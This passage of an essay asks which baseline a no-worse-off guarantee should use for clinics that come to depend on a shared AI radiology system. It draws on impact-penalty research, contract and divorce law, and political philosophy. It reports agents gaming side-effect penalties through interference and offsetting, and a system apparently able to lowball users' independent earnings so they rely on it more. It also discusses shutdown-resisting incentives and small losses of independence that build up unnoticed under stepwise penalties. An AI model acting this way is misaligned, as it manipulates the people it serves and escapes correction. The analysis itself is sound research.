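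Private access can change how readers interpret an estimate. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below two and said the real figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both "less than two" and "about two" fairly describe 1.97. If a guarantee compensates a party only when it falls below its baseline, the choice between such descriptions could determine whether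 A gets anything.

Asking the people who use a system doesn't remove the problem, especially if the provider writes the questions. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's survey of how staff used its models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, questions and framing. METR now recommends asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge gains more accurately than the workers do.

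The AI system could also make the estimate, since it may have seen more of a clinic's work than anyone else. Researchers have already used language models in this way. Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory (2025) had one estimate how long the tasks in people's conversations with Claude would take with and without it. The average saving was 80%, which makes a task five times faster, and people used Claude for about 11% of tasks, weighted by wages. The gain in productivity across the economy would then be roughly

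0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.17

or 17%. METR thinks this is probably too high, because people tend to bring Claude the tasks it speeds up most, and the rest of the work in the same category may gain far less. An AI system that estimated A's baseline from A's requests would have the same blind spot. If its training also rewarded reliance, as in Oberman's model, it might learn to give low estimates of how well its users could manage alone.

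The clinics can test for both errors before relying on the system's figures. They could give it the early records of clinics that never joined, withhold those clinics' later earnings, and compare its predictions with what they earned. If it predicts 30 for clinics that earned 44, it will probably also underestimate A's never-joined baseline. An independent body could run the test and settle the method before anyone knows whom it will favour, but the test would require several years of records from clinics that still work without the system.

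## What research on AI side effects learned about baselines

AI safety researchers had to choose between similar baselines when they worked on a different problem. A robot told to carry a box across a room may break a vase on the way, because its instructions don't mention the vase. Nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone, so researchers tried penalising change in general. They then had to decide what to measure the change from.

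Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general formula. At each step the agent, meaning the program that acts, receives

reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

Researchers use the term "impact penalty" for an amount, β × d, subtracted from the agent's reward for doing the task. Here d measures how far the world has moved from the baseline state, and β is the weight on that deviation. With a suitable β, an agent will go round a vase, because breaking it would save only a little time. It will still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty.

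The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began work. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a third baseline, stepwise inaction, which is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action, so it includes the effects of everything the agent did before then.

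### Sushi and vases on a conveyor belt

In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent's only task is to reach a certain square. Under the starting-state baseline, an eaten dish counts as a permanent change, so the agent gets more reward if it takes the dish off the belt on its way. The paper calls this interference. Interference doesn't arise here under either inaction baseline, because the customer would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing.

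In another world, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. Under the inaction baseline, which assumes the agent did nothing, the vase is broken, so the agent receives a penalty at every later step if the vase is intact. After collecting its 50 points, the agent does best to put the vase back on the belt and let it break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. Stepwise inaction avoids it by penalizing the agent only once, when it lifts the vase, because from the next step on the vase is intact in the baseline too.

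The experiments trained simple agents with each baseline and three measures of deviation: whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state, how many states it could reach, and how well it could pursue a set of other goals.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Closest guarantee baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Usually takes the sushi | Saves the vase | Entry |
| Inaction from the beginning | Leaves the sushi | Often puts the vase back | Never-joined |
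| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the sushi | Saves the vase | Exit |

The exceptions came from the measures of deviation. With the starting-state baseline, measuring whether the agent could return to the starting state caused no interference, because it could never return whatever it did. Measures that ignored reversible changes caused no offsetting, because they did not penalize lifting a vase.

Turner and colleagues found the same pattern in five small worlds of their own. Their agent kept a pallet from reaching a person under the starting-state baseline and put the vase back under the inaction baseline. With the stepwise inaction baseline and the ability to plan ahead, it passed all five tests. The planning agent had a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing, and nobody has such a model for a clinic.

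### The same faults in a guarantee

The entry baseline (what a clinic had when it joined) corresponds to the starting state. The never-joined baseline (what it would have today if it had stayed out) corresponds to inaction from the beginning. The exit baseline (what it would get by leaving today) corresponds to stepwise inaction, because both include the effects of everything the system has already done.

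An entry baseline can lead to interference. Suppose the clinics' town shrinks, so that clinic A would earn 36 even if the system had never existed. A guarantee of 40 makes the system responsible for a loss of 4 that it didn't cause. A system trained to keep A at 40 might steer patients away from a new clinic they would prefer.

Offsetting is less of a danger because a no-worse-off guarantee counts only losses, so the system has no reason to undo a clinic's gains. Turner and colleagues count gains in the agent's own abilities as well as losses, for a reason specific to their problem. They want to penalize an agent for avoiding being switched off, which lets it keep abilities it would otherwise have lost.

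The never-joined baseline raises the question of how to treat chance events. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) imagine a person who has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase when entering a room. In the 10% of cases where the person would knock it over, the agent should not interfere, and in the other 90% it should avoid breaking the vase itself. The baseline therefore has to reflect what would have happened on that particular occasion, and they don't know how to calculate this outside a simulation.

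In the clinic example, suppose A would earn 44 without the system, but there was a 10% chance that a competitor would open next door and cut that to 14. A's average earnings without the system would then be 41. If the guarantee uses this average, A must get at least 41 even if the competitor opens. If the competitor doesn't open, A can end up with 3 less than the 44 it would have earned without the system.

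### How small losses add up

Stepwise inaction did best in the experiments, but it is poorly suited to detecting dependence because it penalizes each change once and then treats it as normal.

Suppose the shared system can take over one more slice of A's X-ray work each month for 34 months. Each slice earns the system a reward of 3, once, and permanently lowers what A could earn alone by 1. The weight β is 2. If the system takes over a slice every month, the penalties are:

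| Month | What A could earn alone | Penalty under stepwise inaction | Penalty under inaction from the beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| 12 | 32 | 2 | 24 |
| 34 | 10 | 2 | 68 |
| Total | | 68 | 1,190 |

Under stepwise inaction, each slice brings a reward of 3 and a penalty of 2, so the system takes over all 34. A's earning power falls from 44 to 10, although the penalty in the last month is no higher than in the first. Under inaction from the beginning, the system would be penalized again every month for each slice it had taken over, so the penalties for taking over all 34 would far exceed the total reward of 102. It would take over nothing until the final month, when a single slice would bring a penalty of only 2.

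No value of β makes the system stop halfway, because the stepwise rule penalizes the twentieth slice exactly as much as the first. The rule allows every slice if β is below 3 and blocks every slice if β is above 3, including the first few, which A might have been glad to hand over.

A running record of losses could help. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, combines a stepwise penalty with a "control meter", which rises from 0 to 1 as people lose control of the system. The system may not take any action that would raise the meter's expected reading above what it would be if the system did nothing. The paper also proves a limit on the chance of a high reading, but it is weak, allowing up to a 96% chance over ten rounds that the meter will pass 0.9, even if the system makes no other mistakes. The record seems more useful for a guarantee than this proof, since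 a similar meter for A would show a loss of 34 however gradually it happened.

### When doing nothing causes harm

Inaction isn't always safe. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent driving on a highway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. Doing nothing from the start is no safer if the agent took over from a human driver while the car was moving.

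Krakovna and colleagues had already noticed that if doing nothing on a winding road always leads to a crash, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Similarly, once A has closed its department, nobody would read its X-rays if the system stopped, so slow or careless readings may not count as harm by comparison.

Lindner and colleagues want the baseline to be a safe course of action. Krakovna and colleagues disagree in their 2020 paper. They use the baseline to represent what happens by default, which can be bad, so that the agent isn't penalised for outcomes it didn't cause. This is a reasonable defence of inaction from the beginning, but it is less convincing for stepwise inaction, because the agent's earlier actions may be why stopping is now dangerous, as they are for A.

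The 2020 paper also gives an example in which offsetting is desirable. An agent opens the front door to go to the shops, and unless it closes the door, the wind will knock over a vase. If a stepwise penalty includes a forecast of such delayed effects, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Once the agent is outside, the baseline includes the broken vase, so closing the door doesn't reduce its penalty. If the baseline is instead inaction from the beginning, it includes an intact vase, so the agent has a reason to go back and close the door.

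Under an exit baseline, the provider similarly has no incentive under the guarantee to retrain A's radiologists once they have started to lose their skills, because their further decline is already part of what would happen if the system stopped today. A never-joined baseline gives the provider a reason to retrain them.

Krakovna and colleagues recommend inaction from the beginning for this reason. To stop the agent from putting the other vase back on the belt, they suggest rewarding the agent for as long as that vase stays intact. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also lead the agent to ignore harm that continues after the task is done. They add that many tasks have no finished state to reward, and that an agent that keeps earning rewards after it finishes has a reason to resist being switched off. They conclude that researchers need a new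 baseline that prevents harmful offsetting but allows the useful kind. Their point about tasks with no finished state applies to the clinics, since reading X-rays never ends.

Naiff and Goel (2023) add in *Low-impact agency* that reversing an old change can badly hurt people who have since made decisions based on it. If A has turned its reading rooms into a ward, it may not want its old department back. A guarantee can avoid this problem by paying A for its loss.

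Naiff and Goel also consider a compromise in which the agent plans several steps at a time and compares the result with doing nothing from the start of the plan. If the clinics' record restarted every 12 months, the system in the example would take over one slice a year instead of 12, always in the last month before the restart. A's losses would still add up, but much more slowly.

### Recent work on side effects

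Researchers still pursue this approach, and some have adapted it to language models. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, a 2025 paper on agents that consider their effects on others, uses stepwise inaction to avoid both interference and repeated penalties. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) have several overseers, which can be smaller AI models, score each action a more capable agent proposes. The penalty is the total difference between these scores and the scores for a cautious default, such as doing nothing. Its weight rises after a bad outcome and falls after a good one. On programming tasks, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that was trying to cause harm. The method compares each action with a default in the current situation, so small losses could still accumulate unless an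 overseer kept track of them.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a baseline closer to the never-joined one: the value people would get, from the time the agent becomes available, if nobody deployed it. This includes the improvements people would keep making on their own. In a toy example, the baseline is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the state of the world at the start and 3.7 from later improvements, so a baseline frozen at the start would leave out nearly half of the value.

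However, if developers applied this definition afresh to each new model, the baseline for the fifth model would include people's dependence on the first four. Small losses could then accumulate from one model to the next.

Research on language-model agents has mostly considered side effects during testing, as *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of 2,211 runs, the model made a change the user had not authorised, such as forwarding one of two emails with the same subject without asking which the user meant. The test compares the agent's changes with a list of what the user permitted, rather than with a baseline state.

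### Where the comparison with bargaining fails

An impact penalty measures states of the world, while a disagreement point is what each party would receive if bargaining failed. Even penalties for lost options usually measure the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out. Suppose the penalty measures any drop in the shared system's ability to get every X-ray read on time. That ability doesn't drop when A closes its department, so the penalty is zero, even though A has lost 34.

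Threats can also change a disagreement point before anyone carries them out. Suppose the provider tells A that it would lose access to its archive of past readings if it left, and the archive is worth 5 a year to A. If A believes this, its payoff from leaving falls from 10 to 5, and under the Nash solution its fee rises from 20 to 22.5. The archive still exists and the system has done nothing, so an impact penalty would measure no change.

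Finally, the parties can agree to change their fallbacks. If A closes its department in return for a payment it considers fair, a penalty measured against inaction from the beginning still includes the whole loss. Under a test based on authorisation, the closure would be acceptable because A consented to it. But so would the 34 monthly handovers if A approved each one, even if nobody ever asked A whether it wanted to give up its department.

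## How the law protects people who relied on a promise

Suppose the provider withdraws its system from clinic A, and A sues because it closed its department in the belief that the system would stay. A court that ruled for A would have to choose a baseline, which is the position A should be restored to. Judges have faced the same choice in disputes over shops, pensions and farms, and they have not agreed.

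### Three ways to measure the loss

Fuller and Perdue (1936), in *The Reliance Interest in Contract Damages*, distinguish three interests that a court may protect when someone breaks a promise. The restitution interest is the value the injured party gave the promise-breaker, who must return it. The reliance interest is the harm the injured party suffered by acting on the promise. The expectation interest is the value of the promise, which a court protects by putting the injured party in the position he would have been in if the promise had been kept.

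The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law that many judges follow, includes an example in which each measure of recovery gives a different award (reprinted in Open Casebook's *Remedies*). A builder agrees to construct a building for $100,000 and expects to spend $90,000 on it. The landowner cancels before paying him anything. By then the builder has spent $60,000, none of which he can salvage, and the unfinished building is worth $40,000 to the landowner.

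| Interest | Award | How the court calculates it |
|---|---|---|
| Restitution | $40,000 | The landowner's gain |
| Reliance | $60,000 | The builder's spending |
| Expectation | $70,000 | The price, minus the $30,000 the builder no longer has to spend |

Courts usually award the expectation interest, which is the value of what was promised. Fuller and Perdue found this odd because it "compensates" people by giving them something they never had. One of their explanations is that reliance is hard to prove. For example, a doctor who charges the full fee for a missed appointment may have turned away another patient who would have paid the same. The doctor seems to be claiming what the patient promised to pay, but the fee also makes up for that lost chance, and the doctor doesn't have to prove that the other patient existed.

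Definitions of the reliance interest imply different baselines. Fuller and Perdue want to put the injured party in as good a position as he was in "before the promise was made", which sounds like an entry baseline. The Restatement refers to the position he would have been in without the contract, which is a never-joined baseline. The two definitions give more similar results if a court counts the opportunities he passed up. Fuller and Perdue's definition allows courts to count them, but they leave open whether courts should.

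Suppose clinic B, which kept its department, spent 4 converting its records to the system and turned down other work that would have earned it 6. If the provider then withdraws the system, a payment of 4 returns B to where it started, and a payment of 10 puts it where it would have been if it had never joined.

Repaying A's spending would not bring it up to either baseline, because most of its loss comes from giving up its department. A can earn only 10 in the year after the withdrawal. If it also spent 4 on its records, repaying that would bring it to 14. A would need a payment of 30 to raise its income for the year to its entry baseline of 40, and 34 to raise it to its never-joined baseline of 44.

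### When reliance makes a promise binding

Courts normally enforce a promise only if the other party gave or promised something in exchange, which lawyers call consideration. This rule can be harsh on people who rely on the promise of a gift. In 1840 an Alabama man invited his brother's widow to bring her children to live on his land, more than sixty miles from her home. She gave up her home and went. Two years later he moved her to an uncomfortable house in the woods, and later made her leave. A jury awarded her $200, but in *Kirksey v. Kirksey* (1845) the state's highest court ruled that he had only promised a gift, so she got nothing.

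The doctrine of promissory estoppel can now help people in her position. Section 90 of the Restatement, which Open Casebook's *Promissory estoppel* reprints with some of the official comments, sets these conditions:

1. Someone made a promise.
2. That person should reasonably have expected it to lead someone else to act, or to refrain from acting.
3. It did have that effect.
4. Enforcing the promise is the only way to avoid injustice.

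According to the comments, judges applying the last condition should consider whether the reliance was reasonable, how substantial it was and how formally the promise was made. In one of the official examples, an employer promises a worker of 40 years' service a pension of $200 a month. The worker retires and takes no other job for several years. The employer must keep paying, although the worker gave nothing new in return for the promise.

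The third condition can be hard to meet. In 1930 the Indian Refining Company laid off a group of older workers on half pay, then stopped the payments after ten months. In *Plowman v. Indian Refining Co.* (1937), a federal judge assumed that a manager had promised the money for life but still ruled for the company, because the workers had given nothing in exchange. They would also have had trouble under section 90. The company was laying them off anyway, so they had not left their jobs because of the promise. They would have had to show that the promise led them to turn down other work.

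A clinic might have the same difficulty. If A closed its department because radiologists had become too expensive, the provider's promise did not cause the closure, even if A was glad to have it.

### Paying what someone promised or repairing the harm

Section 90 also allows judges to limit the remedy "as justice requires". Lawyers had argued about this while drafting the first Restatement in the 1920s. Fuller and Perdue quote their discussion of an uncle who promises $1,000 to his nephew Johnny, who then buys a car for $500. Samuel Williston, who was in charge of the draft, said the uncle should pay $1,000, because a promise is either binding or it isn't. A colleague named Coudert thought $500 would be fair, since Johnny had spent only that much.

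In *Ricketts v. Scothorn* (1898), decided before the Restatement existed, the Nebraska Supreme Court took the same position as Williston. Katie Scothorn was a bookkeeper earning $10 a week when her grandfather gave her a written promise of $2,000 with 6% interest. He told her that none of his other grandchildren worked and that she didn't have to either. She left her job and, more than a year later, found another with his help. He had paid one year's interest when he died. The court upheld her judgment on the note. It held that his estate could not avoid the promise on the ground that she had given nothing for it, because he had led her to change her position for the worse. A year's wages would have been $520, so the award was probably well above what she lost by relying on him.

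*Hoffman v. Red Owl Stores* (1965), a Wisconsin case, led to a more limited remedy. The Restatement includes a version of its facts, in which a baker wants to run a supermarket and a franchise company says it will set him up in one for $18,000. On the company's advice, he moves to another town, buys a small grocery to gain experience, sells it just before the profitable summer season and then sells his bakery. The company then asks for considerably more money, and the talks collapse. The baker can recover his moving and living expenses and his losses on the two sales, but not the grocery's summer profits or the profits he expected from the supermarket.

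By that measure, the baker gets back roughly what he had at the start. A baseline that assumes he never joined would include the summer profits, because he would have earned them if he had ignored the company's advice to sell.

In *Waltons Stores (Interstate) Ltd v Maher* (1988), a High Court of Australia case, a department store chain negotiated to rent a new building from the Mahers, who would first have to demolish the old one. After the two sides settled the terms, the Mahers signed their copy of the lease and began the demolition. Waltons was having second thoughts but said nothing, even after it learned that the work had started. It pulled out when the new building was about 40% complete. Although Waltons had never signed, the court held that it could not deny being bound and upheld an award of damages in place of the lease.

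Waltons could be liable without making an explicit promise because it had encouraged the Mahers' belief and then kept quiet while they acted on it. A provider might be in a similar position if it knows that a hospital is dismantling its own department because the hospital expects years of service.

The same disagreement divided the judges in the UK Supreme Court's *Guest v Guest* (2022). The case concerned proprietary estoppel, a related doctrine that protects people who rely on a promise of an interest in property. Andrew Guest worked on his parents' farm for about 32 years at low pay because they had assured him that he would inherit enough of it to run a viable business. After a falling-out, they cut him out of their wills and told him to leave his home on the farm. The trial judge ordered them to pay him about £1.3 million, which was half the value of the dairy business plus 40% of the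 value of the land and buildings.

Lord Briggs, writing for three of the five judges, started from what the parents had promised. He reduced the award only because Andrew would otherwise receive his inheritance early, and he let the parents choose between paying the reduced sum and putting the farm in trust for their children. Lord Leggatt, writing for the other two judges, would have awarded £610,000, an estimate of how much more Andrew would have earned by working elsewhere. That figure is close to a never-joined baseline.

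*Proprietary Estoppel in the Supreme Court* (Sloan, 2023) sets out the reasoning on each side. Lord Leggatt thought the parents' wrong was leaving Andrew to bear the consequences of trusting them, so a court should do no more than prevent that harm. Lord Briggs thought that breaking the promise was itself the wrong. He added that harm is hard to value, because paying someone market wages for past work may not compensate him for opportunities he never pursued. That difficulty is a reason to estimate the never-joined baseline more carefully, but it doesn't show that the baseline is the wrong target.

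Lord Briggs also accepted that a court need not enforce a promise in full if that would be out of all proportion to what the person relying on it gave up. For example, if a man who expects to live for many years promises his mansion to a carer but dies within months, she need not get the mansion. Sloan doubts that the ruling will reduce litigation, because its starting point is so heavily qualified.

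The two approaches can give the same answer for a no-worse-off guarantee. If the provider promised A what it would have had without joining, keeping the promise and repairing the harm both bring A to 44. If the provider promised only A's exit baseline, keeping the promise gives A 10, although joining has left it 34 worse off. Under the comments on section 90, damages should not normally leave someone better off than performance would have. A court that followed the comments might therefore award A nothing under the guarantee, and A would need a separate promise that the system would remain available.

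### Spousal support for a lost career

Divorce law offers the closest parallel to an eroded outside option. A spouse who stops working to raise children gradually loses skills and contacts, and the loss may matter little until the marriage ends. In *Economics of Alimony* (1978), Elisabeth Landes treated alimony as compensation for the opportunities a spouse gives up by investing in the marriage. She argued that spouses would invest too little without it.

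Ira Ellman, in *The Theory of Alimony* (1989), proposed a narrower rule, under which a spouse could claim for earning power lost through caring for children or through decisions that made financial sense for the couple, such as moving for the other's better-paid job. Someone who gave up well-paid work simply because she preferred another way of life could not claim for that loss. In the English case *McFarlane v McFarlane* (2006), the House of Lords accepted compensation as one reason for support and approved £250,000 a year for a solicitor who had given up her career to look after the family.

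Compensation can also change what a couple decides while they are together. In the earlier example of household bargaining, a wife refused to move for her husband's new job. The move would have raised their joint income to 110, but after a divorce it would have left her with 15 and him with 50. Suppose a court would order him to pay her 25 a year after a divorce, restoring the 40 she would have without the move. If they moved, the Nash solution would now give her 62.5 and him 47.5. He has 50 without the move, so he would refuse instead.

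The move makes the couple richer if they stay married, but it cuts their combined earnings after a divorce from 80 to 65. Full compensation would make him bear that whole loss. A compensation order of 20 would give her 57.5 and him 52.5, so both would agree to go. The stronger party may therefore reject a guarantee that fully protects the weaker party unless the weaker party contributes some of their share of the gains.

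A husband whose wife gives up her job usually took part in the decision and gained from it. Clinic B also gains, by 17 a year, when it bargains against a weakened clinic A, but it may never have asked A to close anything. Making the provider pay is easier to justify than making B pay, particularly if the provider recommended the closure.

### Protection that encourages too much reliance

Compensating people when a promise is broken gives them less reason to avoid depending on it. Steven Shavell made this objection in *Damage Measures for Breach of Contract* (1980). A person who will recover all her losses invests as if the promise were certain to be kept, and so invests too much. William Rogerson showed in 1984 that this can happen even when the parties are free to renegotiate.

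Suppose A can save 12 by closing its department, but will earn 34 less in the following year if the provider withdraws the system. With a 50% chance of withdrawal, the expected loss is 17, so A should keep the department. But if a court would make the provider pay the 34, A gains 12 by closing and the provider expects to lose 17, which leaves them 5 worse off together.

Removing the protection creates a different problem. Suppose A pays a fee of 20 and keeps 30 from using the system, and another customer offers the provider 30 for the same computing capacity. The provider gains 10 by switching, while A's income drops from 30 to 10. If it owes no damages, the provider has no reason to consider A's loss of 20.

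A court can deal with both problems by limiting damages to losses from sensible reliance. In the example, closing the department makes sense only if the chance of withdrawal is below 12/34, or about 35%. If the chance is 50%, the court would award nothing for the closure. Expecting this, A would keep its department. If the chance is 10%, closing saves 12 against an expected loss of 3.4, so the court would compensate A in full.

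This requires a judge to know how likely a withdrawal seemed years earlier. The parties could avoid the question by agreeing in advance on a fixed payment of, say, 34 if the provider withdraws, whether or not A has kept its department. A would then bear the extra loss from closing and would close only when it was worth the risk. But A would receive the payment even if it had lost nothing, and the provider would probably raise its fee to cover this.

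Fuller and Perdue give a reason not to be too strict, which is that agreements achieve little unless people act on them. They compare the rules on broken promises to traffic lights, which exist to keep traffic moving as well as to prevent collisions. Shavell's objection is also strongest for choices such as closing a department. A's radiologists, by contrast, lose practice because A uses the system in the ordinary way, for the purpose the provider sold it for. Refusing to compensate that loss would do more to discourage use of the system than to discourage carelessness.

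### What a court would ask about an AI service

To bring a claim, A would first need to show there was a promise. Advertising that calls a system dependable probably isn't one, but a specific assurance may be, even if negotiations aren't finished. Open Casebook's *Grounds for Enforcing Promises* reprints *Pop's Cones v. Resorts International Hotel* (1998), in which a frozen-yogurt shop in New Jersey negotiated to move into a casino hotel. A hotel executive said they were "95% there" and told the owner to give up her existing lease and pack up the shop. She did, but the hotel withdrew its offer, and the shop didn't reopen until July 1996, well over a year later.

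The trial judge dismissed her claim because the two sides had never settled the rent or the length of the lease. An appeals court revived it because she was asking for the losses she had suffered by relying on the hotel, and the judges thought such a claim could succeed on a less definite promise than a claim to the lease itself. This reasoning would help a clinic whose supplier told it to go ahead and close its department before they had agreed on the details of a long contract.

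Most providers' terms reserve some right to change or end a service, which makes reliance harder to defend. In another official example under section 90, a distributor mistakenly tells a shopkeeper that he will soon get a franchise to sell radios and can start hiring. The manufacturer can revoke such franchises at any time. The shopkeeper recovers the $1,150 he spent preparing, but not the profit on the 30 radios he expected to receive. If the distributor misled him deliberately and with the manufacturer's approval, the shopkeeper can also recover that profit from the manufacturer.

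A right to withdraw therefore doesn't always defeat a claim, but it may limit A to what it spent on joining, which was only 4. A customer's expertise can also weaken its claim. In *Berryman v. Kmoch* (1977), a real estate broker spent time and money on land he had an option to buy, and the owner sold it to someone else. The broker lost because he had drafted the option himself and knew that paying nothing for it left the owner free to withdraw. A hospital whose lawyers accepted 30 days' notice would have trouble arguing that it acted reasonably in closing a department that takes years to rebuild.

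The same considerations apply to Windsurf, which lost most of its direct access to Claude at short notice. To succeed under section 90, a company in that position would need an assurance of continued access on which it could reasonably rely, however much it depended on the model.

A provider can also do harm by demanding more money while keeping the system running. In *Alaska Packers' Association v. Domenico* (1902), fishermen at a remote Alaskan site refused to keep working unless their employer paid them more than their contracts required. The season was short and the employer couldn't replace them, so its superintendent agreed. A federal appeals court refused to enforce his promise because the men had offered only the work they already owed. On that reasoning, a provider could not enforce a higher fee that it extracted from A during a fixed-price contract. The Restatement allows a fair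 change in response to unanticipated circumstances, such as a sudden rise in the cost of computing. Neither rule protects A at renewal, when the provider owes it nothing further.

A would then have to show that relying on the promise caused its loss. The provider could argue that A chose to close the department and kept the savings. A's reply would be stronger if the provider had recommended the closure, or had known about it and stayed silent, as Waltons did. A must also take reasonable steps to reduce its loss. If it could earn 38 with a rival system, its claim would fall from 34 to 6 a year, even if it refused to switch.

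A's reliance on the promise may not have caused all of its loss. If the independent firm of radiologists closed because other clinics left it, A would have lost that supplier even if A had never joined, so A could not claim for the closure. Clinics that never joined lost the same supplier, and they have no promise to sue on.

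## Which baseline is fair: arguments from political philosophy

A clinic that relied on its provider without getting a promise is unlikely to win in court, but it may still think the provider has treated it unfairly. Suppose the provider now asks clinic A for 30 a year. The system is worth 50 to A, so A would keep 20. That is twice the 10 it would earn by leaving, but less than half the 44 it would be earning if it had never joined. Whether A has a fair complaint depends on which of these two baselines is the right one. Philosophers have argued for decades about how to choose such a baseline, mostly in debates about threats, property and the social contract.

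### Threats, offers and the expected course of events

Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) shaped the modern debate about threats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* explains that Nozick's test compares a proposal with the "normal or natural or expected course of events". A robber who demands your money or your life makes a threat, because people can normally keep both, whereas a travel agent who requires payment for a holiday makes an offer, because nobody normally gets one free.

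But "expected" can mean what usually happens or what morality requires. Nozick imagines a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs a task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, since nobody should be beating the slave at all. Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers, so he counts the proposal as a threat.

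The recipient doesn't always prefer the moral baseline. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) discusses another of Nozick's cases, in which a dealer who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 starts to demand an unpleasant task as well. We may suppose that morality requires the dealer to supply no drugs. The addict prefers the usual arrangement to getting no drugs, so the new demand is a threat.

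Clinic A's position is somewhat like the addict's. If it has been paying 6 a year and keeping 44, a demand for 30 is a threat compared with what usually happens. But this reasoning makes every price rise a threat. Harry Frankfurt objected that a butcher who raises his prices is not threatening anyone unless he takes improper advantage of a customer in his power.

What usually happens is also a poor guide once bad terms have lasted a while. If the provider has charged A 30 for five years and then proposes to charge 28 in return for a public endorsement, the proposal looks like a favour. But judging it by recent practice means accepting the price of 30 as normal, just as the slave owner would like us to accept the beatings as normal.

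The moral baseline avoids both problems, but someone must first decide what the provider owes. If the provider ought to leave A with 44, a demand for anything above 6 is a threat. If it owes A nothing once the contract ends, even a demand for 40 at renewal is only an offer. Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as the standard work, faces the same difficulty. Under Wertheimer's test, a proposal is coercive if refusing it would leave someone worse off than she ought to be and she has no reasonable choice but to accept. A clinic that would fall to 10 can make a good case that it has no reasonable choice, but A and the provider disagree about whether 10 is less than the clinic ought to have.

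### Nozick's proviso and Cohen's objection

John Locke argued that people may take land out of common use if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) proposes a version of this condition that is easier to satisfy, known as the Lockean proviso. Someone may take ownership of a thing as long as this doesn't leave others worse off than if it had stayed open to all.

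*Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality* (Cohen, 1986) illustrates this with a man who encloses a public beach and charges a dollar a day. He keeps it so clean that everyone would rather pay to use it now than use it free as it was before. They have lost free access but gained something they value more, so the proviso allows him to own the beach.

While clinics that don't want an AI system can carry on as before, its provider seems to have even less to answer for. It resembles a medical researcher in Nozick's book who makes a new drug from plentiful ingredients and so takes nothing that anyone else needed. Once its customers have lost every other way of getting X-rays read, the provider is closer to Nozick's owner of a desert water hole who finds that all the other holes have dried up. The owner did nothing to cause this, yet the proviso now stops him from charging whatever he likes.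 Nozick makes an exception if the hole survived because the owner took special precautions, but that exception fits clinic B, which paid to keep its own department, better than it fits the provider.

Cohen's objection is that Nozick compares ownership with only one alternative. Suppose Ann and Ben each grow 10 bushels of wheat on common land. Ann takes all the land and hires Ben to work under her direction. She is a good organiser, so they now grow 26 bushels, of which she pays him 11. Cohen states the example in letters, and these numbers are invented to fit it:

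| What happens to the land | Ann gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|
| It stays common | 10 | 10 |
| Ann takes it | 15 | 11 |
| Ben takes it and organises as well as Ann | 11 | 15 |
| Ben takes it and organises better than Ann | 16 | 17 |

Nozick's proviso permits Ann's ownership because Ben gets 11, more than the 10 he would get from common land. But if Ben is as good an organiser as Ann, he could have had 15 by acting first, and he may have held back only out of consideration for her. If he is a better organiser, both of them are worse off than they would have been had he owned the land, yet the proviso still permits her ownership. It would do so even if Ben designed the new way of working and Ann only claimed the land.

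The proviso also assumes that nobody owned the land at the start. If Ann and Ben had owned it jointly, Ben could have refused to let her take it until she offered him more. With fallbacks of 10 each, the Nash solution would give them 13 each.

The never-joined baseline is open to the same objection, because it compares using the provider's system only with not using it. Suppose the two clinics could have built an equally good system together for 3 a year each, leaving each with 47. A provider that charges 6 leaves each with 44, which is 3 less than it could have had, even though it is no worse off than if it had never joined.

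Cohen admits that if people may compare their position with any reasonable alternative, every economic system fails the test, including socialism, because somebody will almost always have done better under one of the alternatives. He suggests that John Rawls's difference principle may be more useful. It compares the worst-off groups under different systems, even if they are different people. A split of 33 for A and 67 for B would therefore be no worse than one of 67 for A and 33 for B, and both would be worse than 50 each.

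This seems a good reason to keep the baseline of a no-worse-off guarantee modest. The guarantee is meant to stop people from losing by taking part. Whether the clinics should have owned the system themselves is a fair question, but it concerns how to share the gains, which a guarantee against losses does not determine.

### Buchanan: start from where people are

Anyone choosing even a modest baseline has to decide whose history counts. The economist James Buchanan thought history should count for little. In a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), reprinted by Econlib as *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, he treats existing rights as if people were continually renegotiating them.

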